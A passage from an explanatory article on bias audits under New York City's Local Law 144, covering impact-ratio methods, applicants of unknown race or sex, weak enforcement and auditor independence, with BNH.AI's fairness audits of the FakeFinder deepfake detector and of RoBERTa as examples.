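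Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. One low ratio doesn't establish that a tool is biased, because a full audit on the city's model has 23 categories and one can easily fall below 0.8 by chance, especially in a small group. They cite an earlier study of 13 reports in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The low ratios in their own sample all involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

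Auditors did not apply the formula consistently. An impact ratio cannot be higher than 1 if the comparison group has the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes produced a different comparison group.

### Tools that sort people into several groups

BNH.AI found that some tools fit neither of the city's two formulas, one for selections and one for scores. A tool might label applicants "strong", "possible" or "weak" without giving a number. Suppose it labels 100 men and 100 women as follows:

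| | Strong | Possible | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Women | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The women's impact ratio is 0.50 if only "strong" counts as selected and 1.0 if "possible" also counts. When a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the rules require a separate calculation for each type. But doing that here would give men a ratio of 0.67 for "possible", which would make them look disadvantaged because more of them were rated "strong".

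The firm said the right method depends on how the employer uses the labels. If recruiters interview only "strong" candidates, 0.50 is the relevant figure. When employers use the labels differently, the auditor can report both. DCI did this in an audit for Burlington, comparing the top tier with the other two and then the top two tiers with the bottom one.

### Tools that score people

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

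Few employers choose applicants by whether they score above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants, 15 men and 5 women, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33.

Using the median can also exaggerate a problem. If an employer rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants, a gap at the median may reflect differences among applicants who all pass.

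Kumarasamy told Fleischer-Black in September 2023, after the firm had become Luminos.Law, that the scoring-rate formula was new to the law and that its accuracy for different patterns of scores was largely untested. Some evidence already supported his concern. DCWP had first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to the median. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on invented examples and real recruitment data, and found that both could underestimate bias because each can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

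Other auditors, who audited scoring tools for Morgan Stanley and NBC Universal, followed the method the law prescribed but said in their reports that they would have assessed something different. The city's calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can add the ratio at the employer's real cutoff. That is harder with data pooled from several employers, because they may use different cutoffs. A common threshold such as the median is at least practical there. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores instead.

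### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants can usually choose whether to disclose their race and sex. The auditor leaves out those who do not and reports how many there were. BNH.AI noticed that employers often had this information for people they interviewed or hired but lacked it for people they rejected.

This can make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose it selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 76 of 200 Black applicants, so the true ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one is 0.76. Everyone it selects discloses their race, but only half of the rejected applicants do. The auditor then sees 100 selections among 150 white applicants and 76 among 138 Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.83 and satisfies the four-fifths rule, although rejected applicants of both races were equally likely to leave the question blank.

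An auditor who does not know who the missing applicants are can still calculate how much they might matter. Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all of them belonged to one group, and that the tool had either rejected or selected every one:

selected ÷ (assessed + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (assessed + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.90. Another 30 applicants have no recorded group. If all 30 belong to this group and the tool rejected them, the group's selection rate is 45 ÷ 130, or 35%, and the ratio is 0.69. If the tool selected all 30, the rate is 75 ÷ 130, or 58%, and the ratio is 1.15. A published ratio of 0.90 could therefore be consistent with either a failure of the four-fifths rule or a higher selection rate than the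 comparison group's.

Across the industry, 83% of the audits included applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and several had more unknown applicants than known ones. Under the assumption in the example, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case for each group separately, since the same unknown applicants cannot all be Black and all be white. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as known ones, the share fell to 28%, though they thought this assumption was also unlikely to hold. Even the lower percentage means that missing data could change the conclusions drawn from many audits, but neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools actually had a ratio below 0.8.

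Auditors could narrow the range, because they may know what the tool decided about the unknown applicants. If the tool selected 6 of the 30 in the example and the comparison rate stays at 50%, the ratio must be between 0.73 and 0.96. The city requires only the number of unknown applicants. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate for these applicants too, along with ranges like this one.

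### Publishing a result that cannot fail

The employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex, race or ethnicity is unknown, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. The employer must also state when it began using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits.

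Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score for bias audits. In the city's own example of a scoring tool, 12 of 16 Hispanic men score above the median for "culture fit", but only 3 of 12 Asian women do, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. DCWP checks whether employers obtained audits and gave the required notices, and it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A state audit called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

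BNH.AI called Local Law 144 a disclosure law and told employers to expect attention from regulators and others if their figures fell short of traditional standards such as the four-fifths rule. An employer might therefore publish an explanation next to a poor result, with its lawyers' advice. A good explanation could be useful, since a low ratio may reflect a tiny group or a tool that plays a small part in hiring.

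Some auditors and vendors have issued their own verdicts. One audit that used only test data marked every result green, for "clear". Another auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

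## What the public can see of the firm's audits

Two of BNH.AI's engagements have a named client and published results, and neither involved hiring, lending or insurance. Both were for IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In 2021 the lab audited FakeFinder, a tool that detects deepfakes (videos altered or generated with AI). In 2022 it audited RoBERTa, a language model. BNH.AI ran the bias tests on FakeFinder but only helped plan those on RoBERTa.

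### FakeFinder: a deepfake detector

IQT Labs built FakeFinder by combining six existing detectors, including five top performers from a competition run by Facebook. Two of the lab's staff, Andrea Brennen and Ryan Ashley, led an audit of the tool between July and September 2021. They already suspected a problem because Facebook researchers had reported that the competition's winners worked less well on people with darker skin.

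According to Brennen and Ashley's *AI Assurance*, Burt and Hall advised the lab on a "legally defensible" method, and BNH.AI then tested two of the six detectors, Selimsef and NTech. The test data came from a preview set of about 5,000 videos that Facebook had released for the competition. The set had no demographic labels, so the audit team labelled a small part of it by hand, judging from appearance whether each person was East Asian, Black, South Asian or white, and female or male. Brennen and Ashley acknowledged that this labelling could introduce bias.

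The fakes were "face swaps", which put one person's face on another person's body. The team found no precedent for deciding whose race and sex should count. They tested Selimsef both ways, got similar results, and went only by the face for NTech.

Hall and Burt (2022) explained the method in *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, slides for a workshop at the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. They first compared how often a detector flagged each group's videos as fake, using the AIR with white people and men as the comparison groups. They accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 and considered 0.9 to 1.11 ideal. The range needs an upper limit because a flag protects someone whose face a forger has used but discredits a person in a genuine video. Next they ran t-tests on the detector's scores, and then they compared its error rates. They did not test combinations of race and sex, which Local Law 144 now requires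 for hiring tools.

In the main results below, a false positive is a real video that the detector flagged as fake, and a false negative is a fake that it missed.

| Comparison | AIR | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to white | 1.004 | 6.438 | 0.394 |
| Black to white | 0.821 | 0 | 3.488 |
| South Asian to white | 0.694 | 0 | 0 |
| Women to men | 1.035 | undefined | 2.276 |

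The last false positive ratio is undefined because the detector flagged no real videos of men, and nothing can be divided by zero.

The largest disparity was for East Asian faces, which had more than six times the false positive rate of white faces. Brennen and Ashley attribute this figure to NTech. The other ratios on the slides imply that NTech wrongly flagged about 0.5% of real videos with white faces and about 3.2% of those with East Asian faces. It missed about 2% of the fakes with white faces and 7% of those with Black faces. Hall and Burt gave no counts of videos, so a few mistakes may account for some of these gaps.

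Only the South Asian AIR failed the four-fifths rule, and it is easy to misread. NTech failed the rule for this group even though, on South Asian faces, it caught every fake and flagged no real videos. Hall and Burt nevertheless interpreted the AIR to mean that for every 1,000 deepfakes detected with white faces, the detector would catch 694 with South Asian faces.

The likely explanation is that a smaller share of the videos of South Asian people were fake. If 80 of 100 videos of white people and 55 of 100 videos of South Asian people are fake, even a perfect detector would have an AIR of 0.69. Brennen and Ashley suspected that the data contained too few South Asian examples, which points more to an uneven sample than to a biased detector.

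The AIR for Black faces passed, even though NTech missed fakes with Black faces three and a half times as often as fakes with white faces. The AIR therefore flagged a group for which the detector worked perfectly and did not flag a group for which it worked worse. BNH.AI was right to measure error rates as well. Hall and Burt had asked what would happen if a detector worked better for Biden than for Obama, and the false negative rates are the closest evidence on that question.

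NTech's results also changed on new data. Its t-tests were within the acceptable range on videos from the training data, but on test data its average scores for videos that were actually fake differed by 10.67% between white and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women. Models often do better on examples they have already seen, so a client who tested only on training data could have missed these gaps.

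Hall and Burt answered the question in their title with "Yes, of course they do", and advised fixing the bias and investigating its causes. IQT Labs recommended testing the other four detectors. In their overview of the audit, Brennen and Ashley suggested that combining six detectors might offset the biases of any one of them. BNH.AI's results cover only two detectors, so they cannot show whether this would work.

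The firm kept using this audit as its public example. Leong and Rice (2023) presented the same tables at a conference in *Audits of AI Systems*, alongside an explanation of Local Law 144. IQT and Luminos.Law also developed a role-playing exercise about a fictional version of FakeFinder.

### RoBERTa: names in a language model

Facebook released RoBERTa in 2019 for developers to build into software, such as tools that summarise documents. IQT Labs (2022) credited BNH.AI with helping to define general categories of bias and draw up a "high-level bias testing plan". The lab's own data scientists designed and ran the experiments.

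The team first tested whether the model could recognise names from different languages. *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, by Calix and Ben-Joseph, describes how the team replaced the characters' names in 13 classic novels with names from other languages. They then measured recall, the share of the names that the model found, and divided each language's recall by the recall for English names. Following the four-fifths rule, they counted a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of bias.

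The widely spoken languages all passed, and only Saisiyat, the language of a small community in Taiwan, failed. The team thought the model was relying on familiar fragments of names, and tested this by changing the endings. Adding "son" to names, so that Sofía became Sofíason, improved recall. Adding an unusual string of characters from Saisiyat reduced recall for most languages.

Calix and Ben-Joseph chose the four-fifths rule because they wanted a stricter standard of evidence than small differences in scores. But when a model is usually right, the rule allows large differences in error rates between groups. For example, a model that finds 95% of English names and 77% of names from another language passes with a ratio of 0.81, even though it misses 5% of the first group and 23% of the second.

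In a second experiment, the team gave a RoBERTa model sentences to complete, such as "Nina is carefully holding a ___". Another model then scored the sentiment of each completed sentence from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names had negative scores on average. With the Saisiyat characters added, the average was negative for names from almost every language. IQT Labs summarised this as a tendency to assign "negative sentiment to rare names".

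That summary may attribute too much of the effect to RoBERTa. The name was still in the sentence when the second model scored it, and Calix and Ben-Joseph note that "Satan is carefully holding a baby" scores very negatively. Some of the effect could therefore come from how the second model scores the name itself. Replacing every name with the same neutral word before scoring would help separate the two models' effects.

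Calix and Ben-Joseph wondered whether a rare name could send someone's résumé to the bottom of the pile, but they did not test a hiring tool. Brennen found it hard to judge a model without knowing its use, which she told Fischer was "like trying to evaluate the ethical implications of a hammer" (*Interrogating RoBERTa*). She later advised auditors to examine a particular use of a model, because the harm from an error depends on what people do with the result (*Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, 2023).

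### The missing hiring audits

BNH.AI said in 2023 that it was performing audits under Local Law 144. No published summary naming BNH.AI, Luminos.Law or ZwillGen as the auditor has been found, nor has a named lending or insurance client. In *Curriculum vitae*, Hall lists "model audit and certification" among his work at the firm but names no clients. He also mentions audits in consumer finance, but under a consultancy he founded in 2023.

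Burt told Fischer that other clients of the firm were also trying to work out how to examine their AI, but that only IQT Labs was sharing the experience so openly. He said other clients often resisted audits.

The city does not require a summary to name the auditor or the tool, so an employer could have published BNH.AI's figures without mentioning the firm. Fleischer-Black found that two audits by DCI, for The Hartford and the snack company Frito-Lay, left the tool unnamed. Other auditors are easy to identify. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), for the hiring-software company Harver, opens with a signed-off opinion from the auditor.

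New York City has no central register of audits, so anyone looking for them has to search employers' websites one by one. In September 2023 Fleischer-Black checked the city's 20 largest employers and the companies that auditors listed as clients, and found five published audits from four auditors. Lenders and insurers have no comparable duty to publish, so their audits are even harder to find.

### Why employers keep quiet

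The simplest reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Kumarasamy of Luminos.Law observed that many concluded it did not. Paul White, an auditor at another firm, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients had put their audits aside after DCWP narrowed the definition in April 2023.

Whether this position is right depends on what recruiters do. Kumarasamy said that in many cases they would not look through all of the lowest-ranked applications, although employers often insisted that they didn't blindly trust the scores. Recruiters might depart from a ranking if the tool returned too few good candidates or if their keywords had found people with the wrong skills. K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, said that a tool that leaves only 30 résumés for people to read has arguably made the decision about everyone else. It is hard to challenge an employer's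 view of its own process without knowing how many low-ranked applicants its recruiters considered.

Some companies discussed turning off their AI tools for New York jobs, according to Kumarasamy, who did not know whether any had done so. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, suggested that other companies might have interpreted the publication requirement narrowly and shown their results only to candidates.

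Publishing also carries risks. Sherer warned that competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers could collect the figures, and that readers could misunderstand them. The fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 per day per tool for later ones. A year without an audit could therefore cost nearly $550,000 for one tool, but only if DCWP discovered the violation and pursued every day of it. An employer with a poor result might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fines.

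This could make the published audits look better than the unpublished ones. In the three large audits Fleischer-Black found, no reported group had a ratio below 0.8:

| Employer | Applications or applicants assessed | Lowest reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.903 |
| NBC Universal | 4.1 million, from several employers | 0.82 |

Frito-Lay's two lowest ratios were 0.62 and 0.65, and it did not say how many applications it had assessed. Large samples produce fewer low ratios by chance, so good results here do not necessarily mean that employers are hiding bad ones.

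A larger search also found few published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led from Cornell University, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool. Fewer than 5% of the employers had therefore posted an audit, but the share that complied with the law is unknown. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct.

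DCWP could find out by asking employers for their records, but the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found that DCWP had done little checking. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters did not reach the right place.

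Relying on complaints works poorly for this law because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected the application, and would not know that an audit was missing.

### Who pays the auditor?

Publishing more audits would help the public only if the auditors were reliable, but the audited companies usually choose and pay them. The yearly audits under Local Law 144 also give auditors a reason to keep their clients. An auditor who wants to keep a client could get a better ratio without falsifying anything, because the rules leave room for choices such as which years of data to use.

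BNH.AI's founders, Hall and Burt, asked "Who audits the auditors?" in their 2022 slides and warned that without clear standards audits often turn into "tech-washing and marketing exercises". Leong, then a partner at the firm, wrote *AI Audits: Who, When, How... Or Even If?* (2023) with Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Albert Fox Cahn, a civil-rights lawyer. They defended audits as part of responsible management of AI, but took seriously the fear of "audit-washing", in which companies exploit loopholes to look compliant without a meaningful review.

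In the same slides, BNH.AI advertised audits, help fixing the problems found, documents attesting that the client had dealt with those problems properly, and software to automate the work. A firm that provides all of these services to one client judges its own advice. It also has a financial reason to find problems it can be paid to fix, and then to conclude that the fix worked.

Lawyers have an additional conflict because they owe loyalty to their clients. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court called the independent auditor of a company's accounts a "public watchdog" and contrasted that role with a lawyer's role as confidential adviser and advocate. Hall and Burt named the D.C. Bar's rules as the code of ethics for their FakeFinder audit. Those rules hold lawyers to high standards of honesty, but they are designed mainly to protect clients and the legal system, not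 job applicants.

DCWP's independence rules exclude the clearest conflicts of interest, but they let the employer choose and pay the auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the research group Data & Society studied the New York audits in late 2023. The resulting paper, *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), reported wide disagreement in the industry about what made someone a legitimate auditor.

There is a reasonable case for letting a company's own lawyers test its models in private, as long as nobody presents the result as an independent audit. Burt told Fischer that data scientists often look up fairness metrics and apply them without understanding the law, and that lawyers can arrive to find "a mess". A confidential test can take place before the model affects anyone, whereas a Local Law 144 audit normally uses records of applicants the tool has already assessed. Clients may also share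 more data if they know the results will stay private, though they can ignore a private warning.

One solution is to have someone other than the adviser who helped with the tests vouch for them. In the Harver audit, the company did its own bias testing, and BABL AI checked its methods, controls and claims, much as an accountant checks a company's books. This approach doesn't settle the question of payment, and it makes the audit depend heavily on tests the company designed.

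Other proposals would give someone outside the company more control. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues for professional AI auditors under government oversight, modeled on financial auditing. In *A Practitioner's Perspective*, an IQT Labs presentation, Chadda (2023) suggested a trusted "evaluation authority" to run standard tests on data that developers could not see in advance. Even without new institutions, an auditor can insist on the right to publish all its findings and disclose its contract and fee. But a company that expects a bad result can still hire someone else, unless the law requires every auditor to work on those terms.
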